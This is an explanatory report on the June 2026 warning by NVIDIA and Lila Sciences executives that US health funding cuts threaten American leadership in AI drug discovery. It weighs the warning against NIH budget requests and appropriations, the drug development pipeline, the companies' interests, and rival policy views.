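# The warning that US health funding cuts could cost the country its lead in AI drug discovery

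## What the executives said in June 2026, and the background

AI drug discovery uses machine learning to choose disease targets, the genes or proteins a medicine should act on, and to find or design molecules that act on them. Private companies do most of this work, but much of the biology it relies on comes from government-funded research. In the United States, the main funder is the National Institutes of Health (NIH), a federal agency. Since 2025 the Trump administration and Congress have disagreed about how much the NIH should spend.

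In June 2026 two executives, Kimberly Powell of the chipmaker NVIDIA and Geoffrey von Maltzahn of the start-up Lila Sciences, told a business conference that falling behind in AI-driven science would seriously harm the United States. Powell linked the danger to the withdrawal of funding. Their printed remarks are a few sentences long and contain no figures on research budgets. Judging the warning requires knowing how much money the government withdrew, how much new drugs and the AI tools depend on public research, what those tools have produced, and whether Europe and Asia are catching up.

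### The session in Aspen

The two spoke on Tuesday 9 June 2026 at Fortune Brainstorm Tech, a technology conference that the magazine *Fortune* holds in Aspen, Colorado. Andrew Nusca, the conference's editorial director, moderated. The blurb on the session page, *A More Potent Pipeline* (Fortune, 2026), is about engineering. It states that most AI in drug discovery stops at prediction and that the harder job is to design the therapies themselves. It does not mention government funding. The funding remark became public the next morning in a newsletter article. *AI drug discovery leaders warn U.S. health funding cuts risk falling behind* (Lazarus, 2026) combines what the two guests said with a claim of Lazarus's own. The headline merges the three people's claims, which are quite different.

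Powell warned that "if we defund now, while the rest of the world leans in," then "we will be left behind." She named Europe and "a lot of the Asian countries" as the places leaning in, meaning that they are spending more. In the words that Lazarus quotes, she did not say how much Washington had already cut, which agency had lost the money, or what being left behind would mean. A country can lose ground in published research and still lead in approved drugs for a decade, because the drugs come so much later.

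Von Maltzahn said that "falling below the scientific intelligence of one's adversary", whether a rival company or a rival state, is "almost like an unimaginable competitive disadvantage". He did not mention public funding in any of his quoted remarks. His statement is compatible with almost any view of the NIH budget, and it would be an equally good reason for a drug company to buy Lila's services.

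Lazarus, the reporter, opens her article by saying in her own voice that Washington "pulled tens of billions from national health funding" just as AI was taking off in biology. She gives no source for the sum and doesn't name the period or programme. "National health funding" might mean research grants, public health agencies or insurance for the poor, and "pulled" might mean proposed, enacted or carried out. Anyone who repeats the figure should therefore attribute it to Lazarus, not the executives, and check it against the budget record before using it as evidence. Elsewhere, Lazarus acknowledges that she is paraphrasing loosely when she writes that her guests said "(more or less)" that the government had chosen the worst possible moment.

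The claim that this is the worst moment for cuts is based on the expectation that AI agents will soon change science. Both speakers argued that the scientific method and agentic AI follow the same steps: posing a question, gathering context, observing, reasoning and acting. An AI agent here is a large language model run inside software that gives it tools, memory and rules so that it can carry out multi-step tasks. Von Maltzahn expects science to reach a turning point like the one that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, brought to programming. He said that it "may not feel imminent" but is "right around the corner". If he is right, a funding gap now would do more damage than the same gap would have done ten years ago.

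The parallel with programming is weaker than it sounds. A coding agent can run its program and see within seconds whether it works, while an agent that proposes a molecule has to wait days or weeks for an experiment on cells and years for a trial in people. Lila is trying to shorten the wait for cell experiments with robotic laboratories, so von Maltzahn clearly knows about the problem. Even if the argument is entirely right, it supports spending on AI in science without showing who should pay. The case for NIH grants to university biologists needs a further argument.

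### Kimberly Powell and NVIDIA

Powell is NVIDIA's vice president of healthcare. She trained as an electrical engineer at Northeastern University and interned at a medical imaging company about 25 years ago, according to Healthcare Brew's *The history and future of healthcare at Nvidia* (2026). She joined NVIDIA in 2008 to get its graphics processors (GPUs, the chips that now train most AI models) into imaging machines, according to *Kimberly Powell*, her profile on the company's blog. She has also run its higher education and research business, so she has dealt with university laboratories as customers.

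NVIDIA sells computing to the companies that develop medicines, and they have been buying a great deal of it. Bristol Myers Squibb announced an expanded deal in July 2026, after announcements by Roche in March and Eli Lilly the previous October. In *Why Big Pharma is chasing the industry's most-powerful supercomputer*, Pecci (2026) notes that all three described the result with a superlative. In January 2026, NVIDIA also announced a joint laboratory with Lilly, in which the two companies will invest up to $1 billion (NVIDIA, 2026). The laboratory will run on BioNeMo, NVIDIA's collection of models and software for biology and chemistry.

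The company also pays for models that it gives away, including biology foundation models. These are large models trained on general biological data, such as protein sequences, that others adapt to specific tasks. Lazarus reports that Lila adapts these models, and Powell argued in Aspen that the field could not thrive on closed models alone. In November 2026 NVIDIA added an open chemistry dataset and recipes for training scientific agents. Giving models away makes commercial sense because every laboratory that adapts one needs processors to run it.

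Two weeks after Aspen, Powell again made the case for agents at the BIO convention in San Diego, the biotechnology industry's largest event. NVIDIA launched a BioNeMo toolkit there that turns general language models into agents for biology and chemistry. *Nvidia bets on agentic AI to turbocharge biotech discovery* (Kerravala, 2026) quotes her prediction that each of the thousands of life-science companies "is about to become an agent builder".

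### Geoffrey von Maltzahn and Lila Sciences

Von Maltzahn is co-founder and chief executive of Lila Sciences and a general partner at Flagship Pioneering, the Massachusetts venture firm that created the vaccine maker Moderna. Flagship starts companies itself, and it formed Lila by merging two of its own AI projects, according to Contrary Research's *Lila Sciences*. Lila began in 2023 and worked in secret until March 2025. Its stated aim is "scientific superintelligence", by which it means AI that runs the whole scientific method by itself, with software proposing hypotheses, robotic laboratories testing them, and the results going back into the models. Lila works on materials and chemistry as well as medicine.

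By the time of the session, Lila had raised $550 million. It raised $200 million in seed money when it announced its plans, $235 million in September 2025 (Fierce Biotech, *Flagship's Lila Sciences lands $235M to expand AI-powered autonomous research labs*), and $115 million that October. The October funding valued Lila at more than $1.3 billion, according to Reuters' *Exclusive-AI lab Lila Sciences tops $1.3 billion valuation with new Nvidia backing* (2025).

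Lila Sciences' new investors help to explain the talk of adversaries. *Announcing Lila's $350M Series A and Incredible Partners on Our Mission* (2025) lists IQT, which invests on behalf of US intelligence agencies, and NVentures, NVIDIA's venture capital arm. In it, von Maltzahn credits the new backers with "conviction in Lila's role in national security". NVIDIA, Powell's employer, therefore already owned part of Lila when she and von Maltzahn spoke together in Aspen.

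NVentures may have been about to buy more of Lila. On 3 June, six days before the session, Bloomberg reported that Lila was in talks to raise about $2 billion at a valuation of about $8.5 billion before the new money, with NVentures and California's public pension fund as the anchor investors. The report, Bloomberg Tax's *Lila Sciences Said in Talks for Funds at $8.5 Billion Valuation* (2026), relies on anonymous sources, and Lila declined to comment. If the report is right, Lila's value had risen more than sixfold in eight months, and its chief executive was trying to sell shares to the same kind of investors he told that a turning point was near.

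### What the companies stand to gain

Both companies would profit from more spending on AI in science, and the Genesis Mission is a more direct source of that money than NIH grants. President Trump set up the Genesis Mission, a federal programme for AI in science, by executive order in November 2025. The Department of Energy leads the programme and lists both LILA and NVIDIA among its partner organisations. In July 2026, the administration announced more than $5 billion for it (White House, *Trump Administration Announces More Than $5 Billion for the Genesis Mission*, 2026).

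Lila won three first-phase awards that month, none of them for medicine. Lila Sciences' *Powering American Science* (2026) describes one project that converts waste carbon into chemicals, one that makes polyethylene from captured carbon, and one that studies how certain semiconductors fail. Successful teams may apply for larger second-phase awards. Lila's newest corporate partnership also focuses on materials. On 1 December 2026, Amazon committed up to $100 million to a venture that pairs its researchers with Lila's laboratories to test coolants, fuels and packaging, according to Newsroom America.

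NVIDIA's stake in federal science is older and larger. It has worked with the national laboratories for more than two decades and is building the Energy Department's largest supercomputer for science, at Argonne National Laboratory near Chicago. In October 2026 it promised $1 billion over five years for university research, quantum computing and cloud providers that serve government. Constantin (2026), in *Nvidia commits $1 billion to US science over five years*, notes that the company did not say how it would divide the money. Spread evenly, it comes to $200 million a year, about what the NIH spends in a day and a half.

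This means the companies' interests don't fully match the warning. If the government moved a few billion dollars from university biology to supercomputers and autonomous laboratories, NVIDIA and Lila might well do better that year. They would do worse later if biology produced fewer new findings and their customers had less to work on. NVIDIA also earns money when other countries invest in AI, since its chips power Europe's JUPITER supercomputer among many others, so it benefits when every government feels behind.

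Whether the United States falls behind when it cuts research depends on how research turns into drugs, not on who gives the warning, so the executives' financial interest is not a sufficient reason to dismiss it. That interest does affect how much weight their unsupported claims deserve. An executive who profits from urgency has a reason to overstate how near the breakthrough is and how fast rivals are moving, and the Aspen remarks offer no evidence on either point.

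The interest also gives Powell some reason to keep quiet, because her company depends on good relations with the administration that proposed the cuts. Four months later NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that Trump's Genesis Mission "is launching a new golden age of American discovery". Powell's complaint about defunding fits awkwardly with that praise, which is weak evidence that she meant what she said, but not that she was right.

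### The NIH and the federal budget

The NIH is part of the Department of Health and Human Services and consists of 27 institutes and centres, most of which cover a disease or an organ, such as the National Cancer Institute. Its budget is a little under $50 billion a year. It runs its own laboratories, mainly in Bethesda, Maryland, but more than 80% of the money goes to researchers elsewhere, mostly at universities and teaching hospitals. A scientist proposes a project, a panel of outside experts scores the proposal, and the institute funds the highest-scoring ones until its money runs out. The standard grant lasts four or five years. Most of this research is about how bodies and diseases work. The NIH also pays for some human trials, though it seldom takes a drug all the way to market.

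Arguments about cuts most often go wrong over what "the budget" means, because the money passes through several stages and can be cut at any of them. The US fiscal year runs from 1 October to 30 September and is named for the year in which it ends, so fiscal year 2026 began in October 2025.

The president first sends Congress a budget request, which has no legal force and which Congress often ignores. The House and the Senate then write an appropriation, the law that grants each agency its money, and the president signs it. Congress usually misses the October deadline. It then passes a stopgap law that keeps spending near the previous year's level, or parts of the government shut down.

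After Congress appropriates money for the NIH, the White House budget office releases it to the agency in portions. The NIH then makes obligations, which are legal commitments to pay, for instance by awarding a grant. The cash leaves the Treasury later, as researchers spend it. Most of the NIH's appropriation expires if the agency has not obligated it by 30 September. A 1974 law bars the president from simply refusing to spend what Congress has appropriated, but delays in releasing money or reviewing applications can slow awards without a vote in Congress. An agency can also terminate a grant that is under way and take back money it had obligated.

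The number of new grants can also fall without any cut in spending. The NIH has traditionally paid for a grant year by year, out of each year's budget. Under multiyear funding, it pays for all the years at once out of a single budget. An institute with $100 million for new grants that each cost $500,000 a year for four years can start 200 projects if it pays by the year. If it pays up front, each grant costs $2 million and it can start only 50. Later budgets don't have to cover those 50 grants, so the drop in new grants is largest during the changeover.

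"Washington pulled tens of billions" could therefore refer to a budget request that Congress rejected, a smaller appropriation, terminated grants or money that the NIH was slow to award. These would affect a laboratory very differently.

### From disease target to approved drug

Drug development starts with a target, a protein that researchers have found drives a disease. Someone then has to find a molecule that changes what the protein does, show that it is safe enough to try in people, and prove in trials that it benefits patients. The durations below are typical, but some drugs take far more or far less time.

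| Step | What happens | Typical time |
|---|---|---|
| Target research | Biologists work out which gene or protein matters in the disease | Open-ended, often many years |
| Finding and refining a molecule | Chemists screen or design candidates and improve the best ones | 3 to 5 years |
| Preclinical tests | Tests in cells and animals, mainly for toxic effects | 1 to 2 years |
| Phase 1 trial | A few dozen people, often healthy volunteers, mainly for safety and dose | 1 to 2 years |
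| Phase 2 trial | Up to a few hundred patients, for signs of benefit | 2 to 3 years |
| Phase 3 trial | Hundreds or thousands of patients, for proof of benefit | 2 to 4 years |
| Regulatory review | The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) examines the evidence | About 1 year |

A drug usually takes ten to fifteen years to go from the first work on the molecule to approval. Roughly nine in ten drugs that enter Phase 1 never reach the market, most commonly because they do not help patients enough. The molecule often does exactly what its designers wanted, but the target matters less than they had thought. Better chemistry cannot make such a drug effective, so knowledge of disease biology is very valuable to the companies further down the table.

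AI drug discovery applies mostly to the first two rows. It can suggest targets and cut the number of molecules that chemists have to make and test. Trials take about as long as before, because patients still have to take the drug and doctors have to wait to see what happens. Evidence from computer simulation, called in silico evidence, might one day replace some of that waiting. Powell expects regulators to accept it eventually, but not yet.

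Public research money mainly funds the work in the top row, the stage furthest from patients. A biologist who loses a grant in 2026 might have found a target in 2029, and a drug against that target might have reached patients in the early 2040s. Nobody can count these missing drugs now, so anyone who wants to test Powell's prediction has to look at earlier budgets and whether drugs followed from them.

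## The main views on the warning

In one sentence in Aspen, Powell made an argument that think tanks and medical schools have made at length. The Trump administration replies that it is reforming American science, not retreating from it. A looser group of economists, drug-industry analysts and former officials thinks the size of the NIH budget matters less than either side supposes. Few people in these camps deny that public research has led to valuable medicines, but they disagree about what now keeps laboratory findings from becoming drugs that work.

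### The case that cuts will cost the country its lead

The fullest version of the warning comes from the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank. Sandra Barbosu and Sarina Fereydooni wrote ITIF's *How NIH-Funded Science Supports US Biopharmaceutical Innovation* in response to the president's fiscal year 2026 budget request, which asked Congress to cut the NIH by about 40%. Congress refused, so their most alarming passages describe a cut that never became law, but their reasoning doesn't depend on the size of the cut.

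In this view, companies will pay for the long, expensive work of turning a known target into a medicine, but they have much less reason to study how cells work, because they can't predict which findings will be useful or stop competitors from using them. One of ITIF's examples is Gleevec, a leukaemia drug. In 1960 Peter Nowell and David Hungerford found an abnormal chromosome in patients with chronic myeloid leukaemia. Over the next three decades other researchers, some of them with NIH money, worked out that the abnormality fuses two genes and that the fused gene drives the cancer. That discovery allowed the oncologist Brian Druker and scientists at Novartis to look for a molecule that blocked the fused gene's protein. The FDA approved Gleevec in 2001, 41 years after the first observation, and the share of patients who survived five years rose from about 30% to 89%.

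No company in 1960 would have funded research toward a product it couldn't sell until 2001. We can't tell from a success picked out afterwards how much other research led nowhere, or whether someone else would have found the gene anyway. But the example does show how decades can pass between a grant and the drug that depends on it, which makes the dependence easy to overlook.

The next step in the argument is that AI makes public research more valuable. If software can find a molecule for a known target in months instead of years, drug discovery is limited more by the supply of targets and data. ITIF notes that AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, was trained on decades of publicly funded protein data. A country that buys the new tools but underfunds the biology research they depend on gets less out of both. The executives in Aspen cared most about this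 part of the argument.

The same technology could support the opposite conclusion. If AI agents let ten biologists do the work of twenty, a government could trim its research budget and lose nothing. Neither executive addresses this in the remarks that Lazarus quotes. Whether such a cut would be harmless depends on how much of the cost of biology is thinking, which agents might make cheap, and how much is animals, chemicals, equipment and patients.

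Two groups warn about competition from other countries. The Association of American Medical Colleges (AAMC), which represents medical schools and teaching hospitals, is mostly concerned about losing researchers. In a statement to Congress in April 2025, AAMC (2025) said that the United States still had the strongest medical research capacity in the world, but warned that other countries had raised their spending and that talented researchers might return home for better opportunities. The Ad Hoc Group for Medical Research, a coalition that lobbies for the NIH budget, argues that China is expanding its incentives for biomedical companies while American funding is uncertain, and that the profits from new treatments could move overseas.

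One objection to the warning is that it may not matter where a discovery happens, because scientists publish their results and a company in Boston can read a paper from Shanghai the day it appears. ITIF replies that other governments invest for their own benefit and that relying on their science would leave the United States dependent on rivals. That reply is hard to reconcile with ITIF's own description of basic science as a public good, which anyone can use once it exists. ITIF's writing on biotechnology clusters offers a better answer, which is that skilled people, equipment and working habits mostly stay where they are, even when findings are published. About 1,000 biotechnology companies have gathered around the universities of Boston and Cambridge, in large part to be near the laboratories.

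The clusters also support the last step of the argument, that a lost lead is hard to win back. When a laboratory closes, its staff scatter and its students take up other work, and restoring the budget five years later doesn't bring them back together. Von Maltzahn also argues that the turning point he expects would change science "forever thereafter". If so, a country that misses it may not get another chance to lead.

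But the time it takes to build these clusters also protects the leader. ITIF itself writes that competitors cannot copy them quickly. If so, a few years of reduced funding would do little to move Boston's industry to Shanghai. The warning therefore holds only if a lead can be lost much faster than it was built. This is possible, because a university can dismiss a team in a week and take ten years to form another, but ITIF mostly asserts it rather than demonstrating it.

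Among those who hold this view, ITIF wants the NIH budget to grow at least as fast as the economy, measured in current dollars. AAMC, which represents medical schools, has called for the immediate release of money that Congress had already approved, because a laboratory that waits nine months for a grant may have lost its staff by then. AAMC called the administration's request for another cut in fiscal year 2027 "a stark departure from decades of bipartisan commitment". Its members receive a large share of NIH grants, so it has at least as direct an interest in the outcome as NVIDIA or Lila.

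Writing for ITIF, Barbosu and Fereydooni say they understand the administration's anger about parts of the NIH's handling of the pandemic and its lack of openness about risky virus research in Wuhan. They also accept that some institutions at times put identity ahead of merit. But they object to funding cuts as the remedy, and would instead hold the officials responsible to account and leave the research alone.

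### The administration's case for reform

Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, gave the fullest statement of the administration's thinking in his July 2026 report to the president, *Science: A New Golden Age* (Kratsios, 2026). He agrees with ITIF about more than the public quarrel suggests. He writes that government must support research that markets neglect, that federally funded science still earns taxpayers a high return, and that the country faces a rival whose research spending matches its own by some measures. But he disagrees with ITIF about the cause of the danger. He argues that the United States has put more and more money into a system that produces fewer discoveries per dollar, and that it risks losing first place to competitors that reorganise faster.

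To support this, Kratsios writes that the NIH budget has more than doubled since the 1990s while drug approvals "have flatlined". He also cites Eroom's law (Moore's law spelled backwards), the observation that the number of new drugs per billion inflation-adjusted dollars of pharmaceutical research has halved about every nine years since 1950.

Neither point supports his argument much. The FDA approved roughly twice as many new drugs a year in the early 2020s as in the 2000s. Eroom's law does describe a real and alarming decline in new drugs per dollar of research and development, but that money comes mainly from the drug industry, which spends most of it on development and trials. The decline therefore doesn't show that the NIH wastes taxpayers' money.

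He is more convincing on how scientists spend their days. He describes an imaginary young researcher who takes two to four months to draft a proposal. If she applies to the NIH in February, she will be lucky to hear by the end of the year. If she wins, she and her colleagues will spend nearly half of their federally funded research time on paperwork. The scientists who judge her proposal hold grants themselves and tend to choose proposals that offend nobody, so she learns to propose safe work. Everything the administration offers as reform is meant to change some part of this process.

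Jay Bhattacharya, the NIH director, said in written testimony on the fiscal year 2027 budget that a central priority was for NIH-funded science to be "both reliable and actionable". He proposed $100 million for repeating earlier studies to check their results. Kratsios illustrates the harm of unreliable research with a celebrated 2009 paper on Alzheimer's disease. Other researchers had shown by 2012 that they could not reproduce its results, but it still gathered more than 800 citations and was retracted only 15 years after publication.

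For drug discovery, this may be the best part of the administration's case. A company that builds on a false target can lose years, and an AI model trained on a literature full of errors will reproduce them with great confidence. Kratsios himself argues that AI has made plausible findings much easier to generate, while checking them takes about as much work as before. He wants automated systems that rerun the analysis behind a paper and compare the result with the paper's claims. The NIH is also planning an office of metascience, the study of how research works. Kratsios wrote in July that the agency had already created one, but in October the NIH (2026) still described it as a plan.

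The NIH gave major research grants to 1,648 early-career scientists in fiscal year 2026, its highest number on record and 25% above the ten-year average. It will also try to recruit 100 more to its own laboratories over three years. Bhattacharya describes the aim as "giving exceptional scientists the freedom to pursue bold ideas". Scientists do become principal investigators, who lead grants, later than they once did, but the change is not recent. By Kratsios's figures, the average age of new principal investigators rose from 36 to 42 between 1980 and 2008. The NIH puts the age at a first major grant at 42 in 2025, so if the two series are comparable, the increase had stopped by 2008. When the total number of grants is falling, favouring younger scientists also leaves fewer for established laboratories, which train most future applicants.

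The administration also wants new kinds of laboratory. Kratsios thinks no existing institution is suited to problems that need perhaps fifty engineers and scientists and tens of millions of dollars over five years. That is too much for one professor's grant, and no company will pay for the work because its competitors could use the resulting data or tools too. His main example is mapping the wiring of a mammal's brain. The National Science Foundation, which funds research outside medicine, has started X-Labs to do this sort of work with full-time staff outside the usual university structure, and the NIH is joining it to choose biomedical topics. Drug companies could gain a good deal from this. For instance, they could all use shared measurements of how human cells respond to thousands of compounds.

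The administration gives AI priority through the Genesis Mission, and the NIH leads its biomedical part, the Bio-Genesis Mission. Kratsios is more cautious about AI than the people selling it. He argues that AI could make each scientist more productive but science as a whole worse if it floods journals and review panels with papers that nobody can check. He compares this danger to a century of fighting forest fires, when every fire put out looked like a success but dead wood piled up for a worse one. He therefore thinks AI will bring no benefit without reform. On that view, more money for the old system would buy less than Powell hopes.

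#### Waste and oversight

Universities add a charge for buildings and administration to every federal grant. Kratsios puts the average effective rate at NIH-funded institutions above 40% of direct research costs, although these institutions often accept 10% to 15% from private funders. He acknowledges that some of the money pays for facilities that scientists use every day, but he thinks much of it goes to university bureaucracy. The administration has proposed capping the charge. When Susan Collins, the Republican who chairs the Senate Appropriations Committee, raised concerns about the cap at a hearing in May 2026, Bhattacharya said he intended to convene a committee of advisers, according to AAMC's *NIH Director Testifies Before L-HHS Appropriations Subcommittee*.

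The White House budget office, led by Russell Vought, has also pressed for more control over who receives grants. In an executive order of August 2025, the president told agency heads to have senior political officials review grants. In May 2026 the budget office proposed a rule that would make such reviews compulsory for all discretionary grants, to check that the grants match the president's priorities.

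Kratsios makes the best argument for this. He writes that voters elect a government to decide what public money is for, and that scientists should then be free to decide how to do the research. He adds that an investor who backs bad projects goes broke, while a federal official who turns down a breakthrough suffers no penalty. Senator John Kennedy of Louisiana says more bluntly in Roll Call's *Lame-duck effort brewing to protect NIH grantmaking* (2026) that he doesn't want to vote money for "bureaucrats who can do any damn thing they want to do".

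Other Republicans disagree with him. Collins and the committee's senior Democrat, Patty Murray, have been drafting language to keep politics out of NIH grants, and Congress delayed the budget office's rule until mid-December. The rule also fits badly with the rest of the programme. Kratsios wants quicker decisions, bolder bets and more freedom for the officials who run grant programmes. A political review of every award adds a stage to a process he already considers too slow, and scientists who have to satisfy both a panel and an appointee are unlikely to propose bolder research.

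#### What the report commits the government to

Kratsios's report is a policy statement and does not bind Congress. An accompanying memorandum, signed by Kratsios and Vought, tells agencies what to favour in preparing their budgets for fiscal year 2028. Agencies had 90 days, until mid-October, to submit plans for carrying it out, according to the University of Washington's *OSTP Releases "Science: A New Golden Age" Report* (2026).

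The memorandum matters more for medicine than anything in the report's five chapters. Kratsios and Vought write that much of the growth in civilian research spending has gone to the life sciences while the pace of breakthroughs has slowed. They encourage agencies to increase both the amount and the share of funding for physics, chemistry, computing and engineering, and want them to put fundamental biological research ahead of the broader life sciences. Powell's warning was about biology, and an administration could follow this guidance in good faith, improve American science as a whole, and still spend less on finding the causes of disease.

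The memorandum also calls for more grants of five years or longer, with the whole sum set aside in the first year. Kratsios sees this as a way to free good scientists from constantly reapplying. Multiyear funding also reduces the number of new grants during the changeover, a concern that Senator Tammy Baldwin, a Democrat, raised at the May hearing. COSSA's *Battacharya Defends NIH Budget to Senate Appropriators* reports that Bhattacharya defended a proposed 12% cut to his own agency at the same hearing. Kratsios's diagnosis does not require that cut. Every reform on his list would work at least as well with a steady budget, and several, such as repeating old experiments, cost extra.

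### The case that other obstacles matter more

Some people who know the system well think both camps have misidentified the real obstacle, but they disagree among themselves about what it is.

One group points to the later stages of drug development. Jack Scannell, a drug-industry analyst, and three colleagues named Eroom's law in 2012, and their explanations for it had little to do with government research budgets. They argued that new drugs have to beat a growing stock of cheap, effective old ones, that regulators tighten the rules after each safety scandal and seldom loosen them, and that companies tend to respond to problems by adding staff and money. They also thought the industry had put too much faith in molecular biology and mass screening, which made laboratory work vastly more efficient without making the resulting drugs more likely to succeed in patients. That history is a reason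 to doubt that AI will transform medicine by speeding up laboratory work.

Ruxandra Teslo and Willy Chertman, who campaign for what they call clinical trial abundance, argue that because nobody can yet reliably predict what a new drug will do in people, progress depends on how many candidates doctors can test and how quickly. They want cheaper, faster trials with less red tape. Kratsios partly agrees. He lists three limits that more intelligence cannot remove by itself, and two apply here. Living cells grow at their own speed, and institutions impose rules, including the requirements for clinical trials.

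Even if AI cut the time for finding and refining a molecule to zero, tests, trials and review would still take 7 to 12 years, based on the typical durations given earlier. By this reasoning, a country with average science and fast trials could bring new medicines to its patients sooner than one with much better science but slow trials.

Better knowledge of disease could also make fewer drugs fail in human trials. If the failure rate fell from nine in ten to eight in ten, the same number of trials would produce twice as many medicines, a bigger gain than any plausible saving of time. Much of that knowledge would have to come from research on targets, which is most of what the NIH funds. The argument about trials is therefore strong against anyone who expects faster molecule design to bring quick results, but weaker against ITIF, whose case depends on learning which targets matter.

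Mike Lauer instead places the obstacle in how the NIH awards its grants. He is a cardiologist who ran the agency's funding of outside research for a decade until 2025. In the Statecraft interview *What's Wrong with NIH Grants?*, he calls the system "a house of cards" and blames its troubles partly on past generosity. The NIH funded about 60% of applications in the 1950s but only about 10% by 2025, even though its budget had grown enormously.

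He says this is because NIH grants pay scientists' salaries and also pay the university overhead, so a university gains from hiring researchers it could never afford to keep and from taking on students who have little chance of an academic job. When Congress raises the budget, universities expand until competition for grants is as fierce as before. Scientists then write applications of 100 pages or more, of which about 12 describe the science, and they propose cautious projects because their wages depend on winning the grant.

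Lauer would replace thousands of small grants with a few very large ones. For example, a university that now receives $100 million a year in small awards would instead get $90 million in a single grant and choose its own projects. After some years, experts would judge whether it had produced great science. Lauer would expect most of its scientists to have little to show, and he would worry if they all claimed success. The university would have 10% less money but, if he is right, would do more research with it. This is a thought experiment, and a sceptic might doubt that deans would choose better than review panels, because deans might simply reward the powerful departments. Still, the proposal is concrete enough to test the claim that the budget is not decisive.

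Lauer's views do not support cuts. He credits publicly funded work on sugar metabolism in the 1970s and 1980s, which looked esoteric at the time, with leading to the weight-loss drugs Ozempic and Wegovy. His reasoning also implies that a sudden cut would make things worse at first, because the same number of scientists would compete for fewer grants. He has little in common with Senator Kennedy either. He traces the paperwork to the early 1960s, when Congressman Lawrence Fountain was appalled that the NIH gave scientists money and trusted them with it. The NIH director at the time told Congress that the system worked because of this trust, but Congress insisted on closer supervision, and decades of rules followed.

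Lauer's interviewer, who works at the Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank that studies science funding, was less willing to set aside the question of money. He cited economic research suggesting that the government could double or triple its research spending and still come out ahead. His colleague Caleb Watney criticizes how the government distributes its research money. He compares the country's science portfolio to an investment fund with 90% of its money in bonds that pay 3%, which is very safe but has almost no chance of a spectacular return. IFP, which would also like a bigger research budget, promoted the idea behind part of Kratsios's programme, X-Labs, before the government adopted the name.

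Academic economists don't fall clearly on one side either. Nicholas Bloom and three colleagues found that doubling the number of transistors on a chip now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s, with similar declines in research productivity in farming and medicine. Kratsios uses their work to argue for reform. It supports higher spending equally well, because if each researcher discovers less, a country needs more researchers to keep up.

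Another study that Kratsios relies on has the same ambiguity. The economists Pierre Azoulay, Joshua Graff Zivin and Gustavo Manso compared NIH-funded scientists with equally accomplished ones supported by the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a charity that funds people for years at a time and tolerates early failure. The charity's scientists published high-impact papers at nearly twice the rate. But they also receive about $10 million each over seven years, which is more than five times as much per year as a standard NIH grant. Freedom seems to help, but the comparison can't show that it can replace money.

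These critics would spend an extra billion dollars in different ways. Teslo and Chertman would put it into running trials, Lauer into a few large grants to institutions, and Watney into riskier projects. Scannell's analysis gives reason to doubt that more molecular biology would help much, whereas Lauer's favourite example is a fundamental finding that led to a blockbuster drug. They all believe that a country can raise its research budget and still get disappointing results if it changes nothing else.

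### The five questions on which the views part

1. How much has the government actually cut? Powell's word was "defund", and ITIF's figures come from a request that Congress rejected. If the money kept flowing, the warning is about something that might happen. If grants dried up anyway, the damage may have begun without a vote.
2. What does public research money add to new drugs, and could private money replace it? ITIF needs the contribution to be large and companies to be unwilling to take over. Lauer's argument implies that the last dollars achieve much less than the first.
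3. How far does AI drug discovery depend on public science? If the best models can now learn from data that companies generate in their own laboratories, the link between NIH grants and American leadership in AI is weaker than the Aspen speakers implied.
4. What has AI delivered so far? Von Maltzahn thinks a breakthrough is close. The critics of the trial system expect AI to produce many more candidates and, for years, few additional medicines.
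5. Are Europe and Asia gaining on the United States? ITIF and Kratsios both say that rivals are closing in, and they draw opposite lessons from it. Rising budgets abroad would not settle the matter, because a country can spend more without discovering more, and can discover more without turning its discoveries into drugs.

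## How much US health research funding has been cut

The White House has asked Congress to cut the NIH's budget by tens of billions of dollars. Congress has refused, and the total budget has hardly changed since 2024. But the NIH awarded thousands fewer grants in 2025 and 2026 than in 2024, and it awarded many of them months late.

### What the White House requested and what Congress granted

For fiscal year (FY) 2026, President Trump requested $27.9 billion for the NIH, $19.1 billion or 40.6% less than the agency had the year before. The request also proposed closing four of the agency's institutes and centres and merging 19 others into eight, according to the Congressional Research Service's *National Institutes of Health (NIH) Funding* (2026). The NIH estimated that it could award 4,312 competitive research grants on that budget, compared with 10,086 in FY2024.

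Congress instead gave the NIH $47.5 billion, in a law that Trump signed on 3 February 2026. That was $458 million, or 1.0%, more than in FY2025, and the law kept all the institutes. The year before, Congress had cut the NIH's budget by $276 million, or 0.6%. Nearly all of that cut fell on brain research and precision medicine, where a 2016 law had already scheduled funding to shrink. No other cut to the NIH's total budget has become law since Trump returned to office.

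For FY2027 the White House asked for $42.0 billion, about $5.2 billion less than Congress had just granted. This smaller cut would fall very unevenly. COSSA's *Analysis of the FY 2027 House LHHS Appropriations Bill* (2026) lists the request for each institute. The cancer institute would keep its budget, and the budget of the institute of general medical sciences, which funds much of the basic biology that isn't tied to one disease, would change by no more than 1%. The genome institute would lose 7%, the infectious disease institute would lose $1.8 billion (28%), and the institute on minority health would get nothing. The FY2026 request was a greater threat to drug discovery in general, because it would have cut each of the eight merged institutes by at least 21%.

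Congress has not settled the FY2027 budget. The House Appropriations Committee approved a bill on 9 June that would give the NIH $100 million more than in FY2026. The Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) released the text of its bill on 16 November. That bill would add $500 million, according to the American Institute of Biological Sciences newsletter *Latest Public Policy Report* (2026). A stopgap law has funded the government since October and expires on 11 December 2026.

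The White House also wanted less money for two other agencies that matter to biology. It asked for $945 million instead of $1.5 billion for the Advanced Research Projects Agency for Health (ARPA-H), which Congress set up in 2022 to back risky medical projects. The House committee kept the $1.5 billion. The White House request would also have cut the National Science Foundation (NSF) by 55%, from $8.75 billion to $3.96 billion. The House proposed $7 billion, while the Senate bill has $8.83 billion, according to the Stand Up for Science Foundation's *Guardrails and Oversight in the Senate FY27 Appropriations Bills*. The NSF could therefore still lose up to a fifth of its budget.

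#### The verdict on "tens of billions"

Together, the two requests would have cut $24.3 billion from the NIH, which is the easiest way to arrive at the "tens of billions" in Lazarus's article. But Lazarus wrote that Washington had "pulled" the money. Congress had rejected the $19.1 billion cut four months before she wrote, and the House committee had rejected the $5.2 billion cut the day before. Her figure is a fair description of the cuts the White House wanted, but it is wrong as a description of the research money the NIH lost.

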